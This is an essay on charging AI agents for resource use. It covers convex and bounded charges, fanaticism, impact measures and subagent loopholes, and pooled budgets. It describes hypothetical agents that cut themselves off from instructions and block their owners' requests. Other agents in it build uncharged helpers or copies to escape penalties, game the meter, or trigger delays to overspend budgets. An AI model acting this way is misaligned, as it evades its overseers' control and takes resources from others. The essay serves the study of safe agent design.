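Gridworlds, simulated worlds where an agent moves from square to square, allow more direct tests of priority rules. Peter Vamplew and colleagues trained agents that put staying within a safety threshold ahead of their main goal. The agents often balanced the two well, but during learning they sometimes stopped doing anything useful when they reached a situation where the risk of crossing the threshold was too high.

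A smooth alternative called SFELLA replaces the threshold with a curve. It counts a gain of x points as ln(1 + x) and a loss of x points as e^x − 1, so the charge for losses grows exponentially while large gains add little. If the loss were resource use, an agent would accept at most about 1.7 units for a 100-point task and 2.7 units for a million-point task, though these limits depend heavily on the size of the units. Despite this severe charge, agents with SFELLA learned faster in gridworld tests than agents with a threshold, perhaps because a curve always scores the better of two options higher. The losses in those tests were mostly harmful side effects.

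Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, also trained a language model with a strict order of priorities, but put the task first and saving last. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate teachers. The capability teacher specialized in correct, well-reasoned answers and the conciseness teacher in concise ones. The student learned from the capability teacher if its answer was wrong, or if the answer was correct but its reasoning was worse than average for its group. It learned from the conciseness teacher only if its answer passed both checks and was less concise than average.

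The student's accuracy on three mathematics contests rose from 71.1% to 74.5%. For comparison, Jang and colleagues trained the same starting model on an equally weighted sum of correctness, reasoning quality and brevity. This model's answers shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and its accuracy fell to 55.9%. Giving correctness 25 times the weight of each of the other two brought accuracy back to 70.0%, with answers of 13,300 tokens.

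Putting the task strictly first prevented collapse but left little room for saving. The student achieved 46.9% of the conciseness specialist's improvement, but the capability teacher had already achieved 39.2% without any training in brevity, so most of the saving was probably a by-product of better reasoning. In a version with five aims, accuracy rose again, but the efficiency of the student's reasoning, the fourth aim, didn't improve. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that strict ordering can neglect the later aims.

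## Could an agent become fanatically frugal?

The idle agents in the training experiments stopped acting because inaction kept their charges low. But sometimes an idle agent still faces a charge that it could lower by acting. Saving resources then becomes a goal, and the agent may pursue it long after finishing its task.

### Turning off the stars

A commenter on LessWrong asked whether designers could make an AI safer by penalizing the additional energy it consumes or entropy it creates. Entropy measures, roughly, how far energy has spread out and become useless for work. Highly destructive plans usually take a lot of energy, so the commenter expected this penalty to be harder to get around than more abstract ones.

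Another commenter replied, half in jest, that a penalty strong enough to stop the AI from doing bad things would stop it from doing anything except rushing to turn off the stars. Stars produce entropy by shining. The Sun releases roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, so an agent charged for all the entropy in its surroundings could reduce its charge far more by dimming the Sun slightly than by using less on its task. A convex charge makes this worse, because the Sun's output puts the agent on a steep part of the curve before it has done anything. Under strict priority, the agent would try to reduce the stars' entropy production before it considered the task at all.

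The original proposal covered only entropy due to the agent's actions, and that includes putting out a star. Doing so makes the additional entropy negative, which earns the agent points unless the designers rule out negative charges.

The same commenter's more serious objection was that many plans would barely increase entropy while completely rearranging the universe. An energy charge wouldn't prevent those plans even if it never drove an agent to extremes.

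A milder kind of frugality can appear when an agent is charged only for what it uses itself. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that an AI can often change itself more easily than it can change the world, so one that minimizes resource use might develop the equivalent of a function for ignoring instructions. Suppose an agent expects 1,000 more instructions that take 5 units each, and it can spend 50 units to cut itself off from its owners, saving 4,950 units overall. An agent whose reward for each task exceeds the charge for the resources used would lose by doing this. But an agent scored on the percentage of instructions it carries out loses nothing if no instructions arrive, and an agent that puts saving resources strictly first would always cut itself off.

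### Paying for certainty

A convex charge also gives an agent a reason to remove uncertainty about how much it will use. Suppose the charge for r units is r² points. The charge for using exactly 10 units is then 100 points. If the agent is equally likely to use 0 or 20 units, its average use is still 10, but its average charge is 200 points. That is also the charge for using exactly √200, or about 14.14, units, so the agent would use up to about 4.14 extra units to make its use certain. Under a linear charge, it would use no extra units for this.

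In general, the expected quadratic charge is the square of average use plus the variance, which is the average squared distance from that average. Steeper charges make an agent willing to use more resources for certainty, and under a tenth-power charge, the agent in the example would use up to 8.66 extra units for it. So the steepness that keeps an agent from taking much more when the stakes rise also makes it take more to avoid uncertainty.

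Small fluctuations matter little. Under the quadratic charge, an agent that will use either 9 or 11 units would accept only about 0.05 extra units of average use to make the amount certain. Many ways of reducing uncertainty are also welcome, such as setting a time limit on a program or testing it on a small sample first. Engineers sometimes build in this kind of caution on purpose. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (Moehle, 2021) simulates a controller for a battery that powers an uncertain load. The controller minimizes the expected exponential of its costs, which reduces the risk of a very bad outcome with almost no effect on average performance.

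The danger arises when the uncertainty comes from other people. An AI's resource use depends on how many requests they send, which other programs compete for the same machines, and whether its owners change their minds. Suppose there are even odds that the owners will ask for a job that takes 20 units. If we ignore any points the job would earn, an agent with a linear charge would use up to 10 units to prevent the request, because that is what it expects to save. With the quadratic charge, it would use up to 14.14. The agent could also gain by reserving machines that others need or by making its owners' plans harder to change.

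### When the expected charge is infinite

If the charge is exponential, even a simple program can have an infinite expected charge. Suppose the charge for r units is e^(0.1r) points, and an agent repeats a 7-unit procedure until it works, with a 50% chance of success each time. On average it makes two attempts and uses 14 units. Needing one more attempt is half as likely, but it multiplies the charge by e^0.7, or about 2.01. Each possible number of attempts therefore adds more than one point to the expected charge, and there are infinitely many of them, so the total is infinite. If the charge were e^(0.09r) instead, the contributions would shrink with each further attempt and add up to about 15 points.

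The mathematician Peter Whittle called this kind of failure neurotic breakdown. It occurs in risk-sensitive control, the branch of engineering mathematics that Moehle's battery controller comes from. The controller minimizes the expected value of e^(γ × cost), where γ sets how strongly it avoids risk. In a neurotic breakdown, as Moehle defines it, the lowest achievable expected value is finite for one value of γ but infinite for a larger one. This can happen even if every step has a finite cost.

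Whittle's work also explains why the name fits. When costs are quadratic and disturbances follow a normal distribution, the best risk-averse controller plans as if an opponent were choosing the disturbances. The opponent tries to raise the cost but pays a price for choosing implausible disturbances, and a larger γ lowers that price. For example, if the cost is w² and w has a standard normal distribution, the opponent maximizes

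w² − w²/(2γ).

Once γ exceeds 1/2, larger disturbances are always better for the opponent, so the controller is planning against a disaster of unlimited size.

*Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (Al Ahdab and Leth, 2026) explains that for small values of γ, the risk-adjusted cost is close to the average plus a multiple of the variance, which is the ordinary preference for certainty described above. But the paper warns that this cost can be infinite for many common distributions, including some in which the probability of a large value falls exponentially.

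The problem is worse when resource use has a heavy tail, meaning the probability of very high use falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of using more than r units is 1/r³ for every r above 1. Average use is only 1.5 units, and the expected charge under r² is 3 points. But the expected charge is infinite under a tenth-power charge or any exponential charge, however gently it rises.

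If all the options, including doing nothing, have a tail like this, their expected scores are all minus infinity, so the agent can't rank them and the value of the task makes no difference. If just one option would remove the tail, the agent would choose it however low its expected score, as long as that score was finite. It would do so even if the option meant seizing control of whatever might cause the overrun.

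Real resources are finite, so an agent's expected charge would be too. But it could depend almost entirely on the largest overrun the agent considers possible. Under the charge e^(0.1r), a one-in-a-billion chance of using 1,000 units adds more than 10³⁴ points to the expected charge.

### Tiny chances of enormous overruns

Philosophers call this sort of sensitivity fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines it as the view that for any modest gain and any tiny probability, there is some prize so large that the tiny chance of winning it is better than the certain gain. In one of its examples, a donor can give $2,000 to a malaria charity that will certainly save one life, or to research with a minute chance of one day making infinitely many blissful lives possible. An expected-value calculation favours the research even if the chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. *On Two Arguments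 for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) also states the view for losses, saying that for every bad outcome, there is a tiny chance of an extreme disaster that is worse.

Any charge that rises without limit makes an agent fanatical about losses if it maximizes its expected score. Even a linear charge does this, but a steep one does it with much smaller overruns. Suppose an agent can use 100 units to eliminate a one-in-a-million chance of an overrun, and will otherwise use nothing. It does so if the overrun would be larger than these amounts:

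| Charge for r units | Overrun that justifies using 100 units |
|---|---|
| Linear | 100 million units |
| Quadratic | 100,000 units |
| Tenth power | about 400 units |
| Exponential, e^(0.1r) | about 240 units |

With the exponential charge, making an overrun a thousand times less likely raises the size at which it is worth guarding against by only 69 units. An agent with a linear charge can ignore most remote possibilities because few of them involve 100 million units, but an agent with an exponential charge has to guard against overruns only a few times larger than the precaution itself.

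Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on AI alignment, says that to avoid this, a penalty must not grow faster than the probability of incurring it falls. It describes a proposed penalty written as a fraction, to which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected because the denominator could come very close to zero. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort making infinitesimal risks even smaller. The barrier charge described earlier has the same flaw.

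Fanaticism is hard to avoid without accepting something else that seems wrong. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show this in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* with a series of small trades, and their argument also applies to resource use. Using 100 units for certain seems better than a 99.9% chance of using 1,000, because the larger amount is almost as likely. That seems better than a 99.8% chance of using 10,000. After tens of thousands of such steps, the chance is less than one in a billion trillion. If every step makes things worse, and many such steps together also make things worse, the agent must prefer the certain 100 units to that remote chance of an astronomical overrun. To avoid this conclusion, it has to accept at some step an arbitrarily large increase in use in exchange for a tiny reduction in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and find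 it about as implausible as fanaticism, which they call recklessness.

Wilkinson considers fanaticism the lesser evil, partly because the alternatives make today's choices depend on distant events that nobody can affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes an intermediate view, in which a rational person may be fairly fanatical or fairly resistant to long shots, but not in the most comprehensive form of either. These arguments are about which preferences are rational, whereas designers mainly need an agent that does its task safely. They could reasonably choose an agent with some odd preferences about astronomical amounts, but they would have to check that those preferences don't make it dangerous.

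### Measuring from inaction

The simplest way to stop an agent from earning points by putting out stars is to charge it only for increases above an inaction baseline, meaning what would have happened had it done nothing. If U is the total amount used, the charge is the price multiplied by

max(0, U with the action − U with no action).

An agent gets no credit for going below the baseline, so it can't score higher by turning off the stars than by leaving everything alone.

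*Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem* proposes a similar rule for modest tasks that require great ability, such as making two strawberries identical down to their cells. The predicted rate of entropy production in the region must stay within a set margin of what it would be if the AI did nothing. The proposal relies on the conjecture that useful work requires much less entropy production than an existential disaster does. The margin applies in both directions, so the rule would also forbid a large reduction in entropy production.

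Withholding credit still leaves the agent with a reason to offset its own use. If its task adds 100 units, it can bring the charge back to zero by preventing 100 units of use elsewhere, perhaps by switching off someone else's machines. Arbital gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the death rate at its old level to limit its impact. If designers instead charge for changes in either direction, the agent may try to hold its surroundings still. In Arbital's most extreme case, the AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to how it would have been.

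Withholding credit also brings back the penalty on uncertainty, even when the charge per unit is fixed. If total use is equally likely to end up 10 units above the baseline or 10 below it, the average difference is zero but the average charge is for 5 units. The agent would therefore use up to 5 extra units to make the difference certain. Designers can avoid this by applying the rule to the predicted average, but then a large chance of a small saving can offset a small chance of a huge overrun.

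The hardest part is estimating what would have happened without the agent. A commenter on the strawberry proposal objected that chaos makes such comparisons unreliable, since small actions can have large and unpredictable effects. The proposal's author replied that the AI needs only a reasonable approximation. That seems right for one building's electricity use over an afternoon, but much less so for the world's energy use over a decade.

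Better predictions wouldn't settle every dispute, because people can disagree about what "doing nothing" means. If an AI runs a power station, doing nothing might mean leaving the controls as they are or handing them to a human operator, and the two could use very different amounts of fuel. Backup systems cause another problem, which Arbital credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. Suppose two AIs share a task that takes 1,000 units, and either would do all of it if the other stopped. The total would be 1,000 units even if one of them did nothing, so neither is charged for its share.

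### Charging only the agent's own use

Designers can avoid most of these disputes by counting only what the agent itself uses, such as the tokens it generates and the processor time billed to its account. The agent then can't lower its charge by dimming the Sun or switching off a neighbour's machines, and designers don't have to estimate what would have happened without the agent.

The drawback is that the agent can lower its charge by getting people or other programs to do the work. It might also buy cheaper capacity for later. It still benefits from reducing its own future use, so it still has reasons to ignore instructions and to control whatever makes its workload uncertain.

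A LessWrong post, *Laziness in AI*, suggests a way to weaken those long-term incentives. Half of the AI's utility would depend on keeping its work below a threshold for the next hour, a quarter on the hour after that, an eighth on the next, and so on. Exceeding the threshold now to save effort later could never increase its total utility, because the first hour counts for as much as all later hours together. But these shares add up to all of the AI's utility, leaving none for the task. If designers scaled the shares down to make room for the task, the AI would have a strong reason to postpone hard work, because exceeding the threshold in the tenth hour would lose only 1/512 as much utility as exceeding it in the first.

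### Bounding the charge

The direct way to prevent both infinite charges and fanaticism is to cap the charge at K points. A one-in-a-billion chance of an overrun then adds at most a billionth of K to the expected charge, however large the overrun. Beckstead and Thomas show that an agent that maximizes expected value can avoid recklessness about losses only if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be.

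But a bounded charge no longer guarantees a ceiling on what the agent acquires. Suppose the charge is r² points up to a maximum of 10,000, which the agent reaches at 100 units. Further units add nothing to the charge. If resources are valuable enough to justify the maximum charge, the agent keeps taking more for as long as more is useful.

The bound also encourages gambling. The charge for using 100 units with certainty is 10,000 points, while the expected charge for even odds of using nothing or a million units is 5,000, so the agent prefers the gamble. Under an unbounded convex charge, it would not. The agent also prefers a 0.99% chance of using a million units to a 1% chance of using 100, the kind of trade Beckstead and Thomas count as timidity.

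A bounded charge can also stop working without any visible change in the rule. If the meter includes resources that others use, the total may already be above the level where the charge stops rising, and the agent then behaves as though it had no charge. Arbital describes a similar failure that might appear only as an AI becomes more capable. A simple AI may think that most of its actions affect very little, so a penalty on its effects restrains it during testing. Later it may realise that every action affects almost everything and so incurs the maximum penalty.

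Designers can restore some protection by also limiting the value of the task, much like Lee-Stronach's cap on the lesser good. If the task is worth at most 100 points and the maximum charge is 10,000, the agent will still accept up to a 1% chance of unlimited use. Raising the maximum to 100 million lowers the acceptable chance to one in a million, because even that risk then carries an expected charge of 100 points, as much as the whole task is worth. But an agent that can't rule out a risk that small would do better to abandon the task or work on reducing the risk.

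## Will the agent acquire things that make later charges smaller?

An agent that expects to be charged later can sometimes reduce those charges by acquiring something now. For example, the street lamp could think without being charged if it had its own generator. The commenter who suggested this expected the lamp to then take over the world to stop anyone from interfering with its generators. If the meter was inside the lamp, the lamp could build a copy of itself without a meter.

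Under the engineer's broad definition of resources, the generator would count too. The commenter accepted this, provided the lamp also counted the resources used by any copy of itself, even one that didn't care about resources and hid its activities from the original. Both thought that anyone able to build such a capable AI could probably make it count resources this way.

But an agent's ability to trace a resource doesn't mean it is charged for that resource. It might know that a generator powers the lighting while its score depends only on purchases from the grid. And even if all resource use is metered, buying the generator may be a sensible investment.

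### Buying equipment

Suppose a job needs 100 units of resources, and the agent can first acquire k units of equipment that divide the later charge by 1 + k. With a linear charge of one point per unit on both the equipment and the job, the agent pays

k + 100/(1 + k).

One more unit of equipment costs a point and saves about 100/(1 + k)² points, so the agent stops at k = 9. Its total charge falls from 100 points to 19. If the charge is quadratic and applies to the equipment and the job separately, the agent pays

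k² + 10,000/(1 + k),

which is lowest when k is about 16. The total then falls from 10,000 points to about 844. Under a tenth-power charge, the agent acquires about 53 units of equipment. A steeper charge makes the job so expensive that the agent will acquire more to escape it.

These amounts depend heavily on what the equipment does and how the meter treats it:

| Assumption | Equipment under a linear charge | Equipment under a quadratic charge |
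|---|---|---|
| It divides the charge for one job | 9 units | 16 units |
| It divides the charge for each of 100 jobs | 99 units | 79 units |
| It divides the amount one job uses | 9 units | 9.3 units |
| The same, with one charge on equipment and use together | 9 units | 9 units |
| It divides the amount one job uses, but carries no charge itself | everything within reach | everything within reach |

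The first two rows apply to acquisitions that lower the price of resources, such as a bulk discount or access to the billing system. An agent that expects many jobs acquires far more of these, and over a long enough run the quadratic charge limits them better than the linear one. The next two rows apply to equipment that does the job with fewer resources, such as a more efficient processor. With one charge on the combined total, the agent minimizes that total, so the steepness of the charge makes no difference. It uses 19 units instead of 100.

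The danger is in the last row, which describes any meter that records use but not acquisition, such as a token counter. Each additional unit of equipment lowers the charge slightly. An agent that adds up benefits and charges would soon stop acquiring equipment, since going from 999 units to 1,999 saves only 0.05 points. But an agent that puts saving resources strictly first and can't avoid the job would keep acquiring, because it ranks even those 0.05 points above everything else.

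### Splitting the work

A convex charge also rewards an agent for dividing its work among copies of itself. If using r units incurs a charge of r² points, one agent that uses 100 units is charged 10,000 points. Ten copies that use 10 units each are charged 100 points apiece, or 1,000 in all. Under a tenth-power charge, the copies' total would be a billionth of the single agent's. Dividing the work doesn't reduce a linear charge, because the charge per unit is the same however many units an agent uses.

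Copies usually have some overhead. Suppose each needs 5 units before it can do any work, and the job itself needs 100. Under the quadratic charge, the agent does best with 20 copies, each using 5 units for overhead and 5 for the job. Their total charge is 2,000 points instead of 10,000, but they use 200 units instead of 100. Under the tenth-power charge, the best number is 180 copies, which use 1,000 units in total. In general, a charge of r^β leads the agent to use β times what the job needs, so a steeper charge leads to more waste.

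Splitting also undoes the main advantage of a convex charge. With the same overhead and the quadratic charge, every extra 5 units of work requires another copy and adds 100 points to the total charge, or 20 points per unit however much work there is. The charge is in effect linear again, so the amount the agent takes grows with the stakes. A hard limit on each copy also fails, because the agent can create more copies.

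Spreading use over time also reduces the total charge if the meter resets, as with the daily totals described earlier. This slows the agent's work, which is often harmless. More worryingly, an agent that might need a lot of computing power later has a reason to start collecting it now, a little each day, so that each day's charge stays low.

### How firms respond to thresholds

Firms face a similar choice when a tax or regulation depends on their size. Their behaviour shows how people respond when two small organizations pay less than one large one, although firms are only an analogy for AI agents and most size rules have a sharp threshold instead of a smoothly rising price.

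Japan introduced a 3% value-added tax in 1989. Firms with annual sales of up to 500 million yen could use a simplified scheme, which assumed that they added value equal to 20% of their sales. A firm that actually added 35% saved up to 2.3 million yen a year in tax, about $15,000, and lost the whole saving once its sales passed the threshold. Such a firm with sales of a billion yen could get the maximum saving twice by splitting into two equal firms.

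In *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, Onji (2006) compared the sales of corporations in Japanese business groups before and after the tax began. The density of firms at the threshold rose by 12.4%, while firms with sales between 570 and 990 million yen became less common. Onji estimates that the tax influenced the founding of 10.7% to 12.7% of the groups' new corporations between July 1988 and March 1991. In one case, the trucking group S-Line founded a company with the same telephone number, address and representative as one of its existing companies. Their combined sales were 529 million yen, slightly too high to qualify for the scheme.

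Japanese law had rules against splitting, but firms could easily avoid them. The tax office treated a new company as part of its parent only if the parent had founded it by contributing assets other than cash and related parties closely held the shares. Even then, the new company could be taxed separately in later years if it belonged to a different industry. Business groups can rearrange themselves more easily than independent firms, so Onji's percentages may overstate how common splitting was in the whole economy. The percentages also come from owners who had to register companies and keep separate accounts, which is much more trouble than starting another copy of a program.

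Once French firms have 50 employees, they must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found a large cluster of firms with 49 employees and estimated that the rules had the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labour. The cluster included stand-alone firms, so splitting into subsidiaries can't be the whole explanation. Firms just below the threshold also appeared to work their staff longer, at about 1,710 hours a year instead of the expected 1,650, and to invest more per worker. If so, they were using longer hours and more capital, neither of which counted towards the threshold, in place of extra employees.

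However, much of the cluster may come from under-reporting. *Firm Size Distortions* took its headcounts from firms' own tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated them from payroll records, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to about 70% at the threshold. Declared size also had real consequences, since the share of firms with a works council rose from around 25% to 60% when declared size passed 49.

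Garicano and colleagues had thought misreported headcounts were a minor factor, because France had heavy fines and 2,190 inspectors. But Askenazy and colleagues explain that an error in this headcount carried no tax penalty, so inspectors had little reason to check it. Errors in the payroll records did bring fines, and those records show no spike. Under-reporting might also explain some of the extra hours and investment per worker, if researchers divided accurate totals by headcounts that were too low.

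Many French firms therefore seem to have changed their measured size without changing their actual size. An agent facing a charge might also find it easier to reduce its measured resources than its actual resources, and designers who looked only at the measurements would conclude that the charge was working.

### Servants and other helpers

An agent that is charged for resources gets more use from a helper that isn't charged than from a copy of itself that is. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine someone who hates doing more work than necessary. This person seems safe to be around until they get the chance to create a much harder-working servant to do everything for them from then on.

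In the quadratic example, an agent that uses 5 units to build such a servant loses 25 points instead of 10,000. The servant might then use a million units on the job without lowering the agent's score any further. Strict priority doesn't help if the agent ranks its options by its own use, because it would delegate any job it couldn't avoid as long as building the servant took fewer units than doing the job itself.

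Yudkowsky and Soares add that an agent needn't dislike work to delegate it. If it merely wants the job done and then stops, building a harder-working mind may be about as easy as doing the job itself. They consider "push the world in this direction" a simpler and more stable plan for a mind to follow than pushing a little, not too much, and never building anything that pushes harder. They offer no experiment to support this prediction about how minds tend to develop. The incentive to delegate doesn't depend on it, though, because that incentive exists whenever the charge covers the agent's own work and not the servant's.

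### Charging for gains in ability

Designers could instead charge the agent for becoming more powerful, whether or not it uses anything. Alexander Turner proposed this in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, under the name attainable utility preservation. The agent's designers choose a set of other goals, and the agent estimates how well it could achieve each one if it switched to pursuing that goal alone. In a simplified form, the charge for an action a is

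Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|,

where Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could do on goal i after taking the action, and Qᵢ(nothing) is how well it could do after waiting instead. Doing nothing always costs zero.

A generator would help with many goals, so buying one raises the charge even if the agent gets it cheaply and never switches it on. The absolute-value bars make losses of ability count as well as gains, so the agent is also charged for running down its resources. Turner compares the distinction to the difference between the money someone has and the extra money they could make within a year.

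Splitting an acquisition into small steps doesn't reduce this charge. If ten processors raise the agent's ability on some goal by 10 points, the charge is 10 when the agent acquires them together and at least 10 in total when it acquires them one at a time. Under a quadratic charge that restarted with each acquisition, the total for acquiring them one at a time would be a tenth of the charge for acquiring them together. The agent also can't cancel the charge for an earlier gain by giving something up later, because every change adds to the total.

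Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reports that agents with this charge behaved conservatively and kept their options open in gridworlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cell patterns that grow and die by simple rules. The agents had no way to hire a contractor or found a company in these environments.

### How helpers escape the charge

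Stuart Armstrong argues in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an agent could escape Turner's charge by building a helper. In Armstrong's gridworld, a robot gets a reward for reaching a blue button and a penalty if its ability to press a red button changes. The red button represents everything the designers don't want the robot to become too good at.

The robot builds a second robot beside itself and programs that robot to do nothing for two turns and then anything at all. While it does this, the first robot's quickest way to press the red button is still to walk there, and the second can't get in its way in time, so the first robot's measured ability to press the button doesn't change. Afterwards the first robot does nothing forever. The charge compares each of its actions with doing nothing, so it incurs no further charge, whatever the second robot does.

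Designers can make this harder by comparing the present with a world in which the first robot had done nothing from the start. The helper can still walk past the red button, which the first robot couldn't do without incurring a charge. The charge depends on what the first robot could achieve, and the first robot can't make the helper turn aside. If the helper obeyed shouted orders, the first robot could achieve more and the charge would apply. So the first robot has to give up some control to escape the charge.

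The charge still has some effect if the helper actually presses the red button, because the first robot could then collect the button's reward just by waiting, which counts as greater ability. Armstrong concludes that a limit on having a power becomes a limit on using it. For resources, this means a helper could gather enough computing power for almost any purpose, as long as it didn't use that power in ways that affected the goals on the designers' list.

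The part of the charge that covers losses of ability is harder to avoid. If the first robot has to give its own legs to the helper, it can no longer reach the red button and is charged for that loss, unless the helper will carry out its orders. So helpers let an agent avoid the charge for becoming stronger, but not the charge for becoming weaker. Designers who want to limit acquisition need the charge for becoming stronger to be the one that agents can't avoid.

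An agent may not need a helper to reduce the charge, because the charge depends on what the agent could do in future, and the agent can restrict its own future actions. For example, it might rent every processor in a country under a contract that allows only the present task. This would barely change its ability to pursue other goals, even though it would take the processors away from everyone else.

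Armstrong shows the loophole in small worlds with one red button, but each additional goal on the list restricts what the helper can do. Armstrong expects a capable agent to satisfy many such restrictions at once, and notes that the helper only has to reduce the agent's penalty. That seems plausible for an agent clever enough to be dangerous, but the examples don't show how hard it would be with thousands of goals.

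A charge on total resources above the inaction baseline is less vulnerable to this trick. Whatever the helper gathers counts, because the helper would not exist without the agent. But designers would again have to estimate that baseline.

### Pooled charges and inherited limits

The obvious answer to splitting is to pool resource use across copies. If ten copies that use 10 units each share one meter, their total charge under r² is 10,000 points, the same as for a single agent that uses 100 units. Pooling also makes building a servant unattractive, because the servant's 5 units of overhead raise the charge from 10,000 to 11,025.

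Pooling requires a rule about who belongs to the pool, and the Japanese tax office had trouble with this. S-Line's owner was the representative of all 41 of its subsidiaries, but the group held less than half of the voting stock in the company it founded in 1988. A computing platform can apply such a rule more easily because it starts the copies itself and can record where each one came from.

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe such a system. An agent that delegates work must divide its own budget among its helpers, and their shares can't add up to more than it has. They tested this with a researcher, an analyst and a reporter working on 50 topics, and the shares never exceeded the total. One agent still used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. A call's token count is available only after the call ends, so the system can block the next call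 but not the one in progress.

Workers can overspend a correctly divided budget when messages are lost or delayed. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe two workers that share a budget for two payments, one each. The second worker makes its payment. The first worker sends its payment too, but the reply gets lost, so the system treats that worker as failed and returns its share to the pool. The second worker spends that share as well, and then the first worker's payment goes through. The workers have made three payments on a budget for two, although every allocation looked correct at the time. An agent that wanted to exceed its budget might learn to cause such delays deliberately.

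Their remedy is to count the maximum possible charge for an action against the budget until the system has proof of what happened, however long that takes. They prove that spending then stays within the budget despite crashes, repeated messages and broken connections. The proof assumes that every charged action passes through a checkpoint that the agent can't bypass, so it wouldn't cover the lamp's duplicate if the duplicate ran on a machine outside the system.

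Basing the charge on lifetime use instead of daily or per-task use removes the gain from spreading use over time, but makes the agent more reluctant to work as its total grows. Under r², once it has used 1,000 units, another 100-unit job adds 210,000 points to its charge, compared with 10,000 for a new agent. It might refuse jobs that are well worth doing, and it has a much stronger reason to hand them to a successor whose total starts at zero.

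Charging for holdings closes the gap the engineer left by letting the lamp keep a fortune for free. Suppose the agent pays one point for each unit it uses and one point per day for each unit of equipment it holds, and k units of equipment again divide the 100 units that the job uses by 1 + k. The agent would hold 4 units of equipment for a four-day job, one for a 25-day job, and none for a 100-day job. The charge discourages stockpiling, but it also discourages equipment that would have saved resources on a long job. The agent can also keep things in someone else's name, or arrange favours that it can call in later. A charge for holdings then depends on the same judgements about control that S-Line made difficult for the tax office.

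Successors could inherit the agent's limits, whether those are a budget or weighted scores like Nayebi's. Copying a limit to each successor isn't enough, because ten successors with a limit of 100 units each can use 1,000 in total. Zhu and Wang similarly point out that two helpers can hold the same permission to spend, but only one can spend the last unit of the budget. The agent therefore has to transfer part of its own allowance, leaving itself with less.

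For a successor to inherit the charge, someone must also recognise it as a successor. Armstrong points out that a helper need not have anything like a mind. In the gridworld, the robot could send a boulder rolling in the right direction, and a budget can't be applied to a boulder. Outside the gridworld, an agent might pay a company to do the work or persuade a person to do it as a favour, and neither would inherit the agent's charge.

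## Would training with a charge produce an agent that holds back when it matters?

The ceilings and stopping points calculated so far apply to an agent that maximizes its charged score. Designers who train an agent on that score may get an agent that does something else, so the claim that training produces an agent that holds back needs separate evidence.

### What reward does to a policy

Alexander Turner, who proposed charging agents for gains in ability, later rejected the idea that a reward function specifies an agent's goal. Turner now thinks that in many cases reward acts like a learning rate for each piece of training data. The formula for a basic reinforcement learning algorithm shows why. After an attempt with advantage A, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters by

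η × A × ∇ log π(attempt).

Here π(attempt) is the probability the policy gave the attempt, ∇ gives the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, and η is the learning rate. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling η for that attempt. The score therefore determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages what the agent did. The agent might come to pursue the score itself, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

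This is a particular problem for steep charges, because training uses only the charges for amounts the agent took. Suppose two charges are identical up to 100 units, but above that one keeps rising at the same rate while the other rises almost vertically. If the agent never takes more than 100 units in training, both charges produce the same agent, so the steep rise that would stop a maximizer has no effect on this one. Designers can let the agent take too much in simulations, but they can't safely let it practise seizing real data centres.

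Turner's view is reassuring in one respect, because it implies that an agent trained on a charged score won't necessarily look for ways to cheat the meter. Some of the models that collapsed under token charges support this view, since they ended up with lower charged scores than they had earlier in training.

But many policies can produce the same frugal behaviour in training. The agent may have learned to write short answers to mathematics problems, or to avoid using resources of any kind. It may have learned to keep only its measured use low, or it may want something else and act frugally until training ends. These agents would behave very differently from one another if an unguarded data centre were within reach.

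### Would trained laziness last?

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a multinational project that spends heavily on training an AI to be lazy. On practice problems, the project penalizes the AI for doing more than a task needs and for persisting when a problem would take too much effort. They predict the result would be "something like a surface patch". The AI might talk like a lazy person and refuse some invitations to build a hard-working servant, but they expect the laziness to disappear by the time developers have pushed the AI far enough to cure cancer.

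Their main reason is that they believe open-ended effort is a simpler and more stable plan for a mind than limited effort. They doubt that gradient descent, which makes small parameter changes like the one above, would reliably find a deeper fix. Such a fix would have to last as the AI reflects on its goals and changes itself, and would also have to keep the AI from wanting to build another AI that isn't lazy.

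They also point out that lazy people aren't necessarily easy to satisfy. They ask whether someone who claims to have no great ambitions would let a friendly and honest genie wipe out malaria. Many people who would never devote a career to the problem would presumably say yes. As an agent becomes more capable, the same effort achieves more, so a fixed reluctance to make an effort rules out less. A charge on use has the same weakness. If each unit of computing power achieves a thousand times as much as before, an agent that never uses more than 100 units can do what once took 100,000.

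Yudkowsky and Soares guess that companies wouldn't try to train agents this way, because penalties for persistence would spoil profitable agents such as OpenAI's o1. This seems partly right. Companies save money when a model solves a problem with fewer tokens, and many of the experiments described earlier had that aim. But they lose money when a model gives up on a hard problem or turns down useful access, so commercial pressure favours charging models for what they use much more than training them to limit what they acquire.

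*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes their concern seriously but finds it less worrying for AIs of intermediate ability, because developers don't need these AIs to have long-term goals that would be safe to pursue with extreme force. A patch that worked at this level could still be valuable, since such AIs might help with safety research on their successors.

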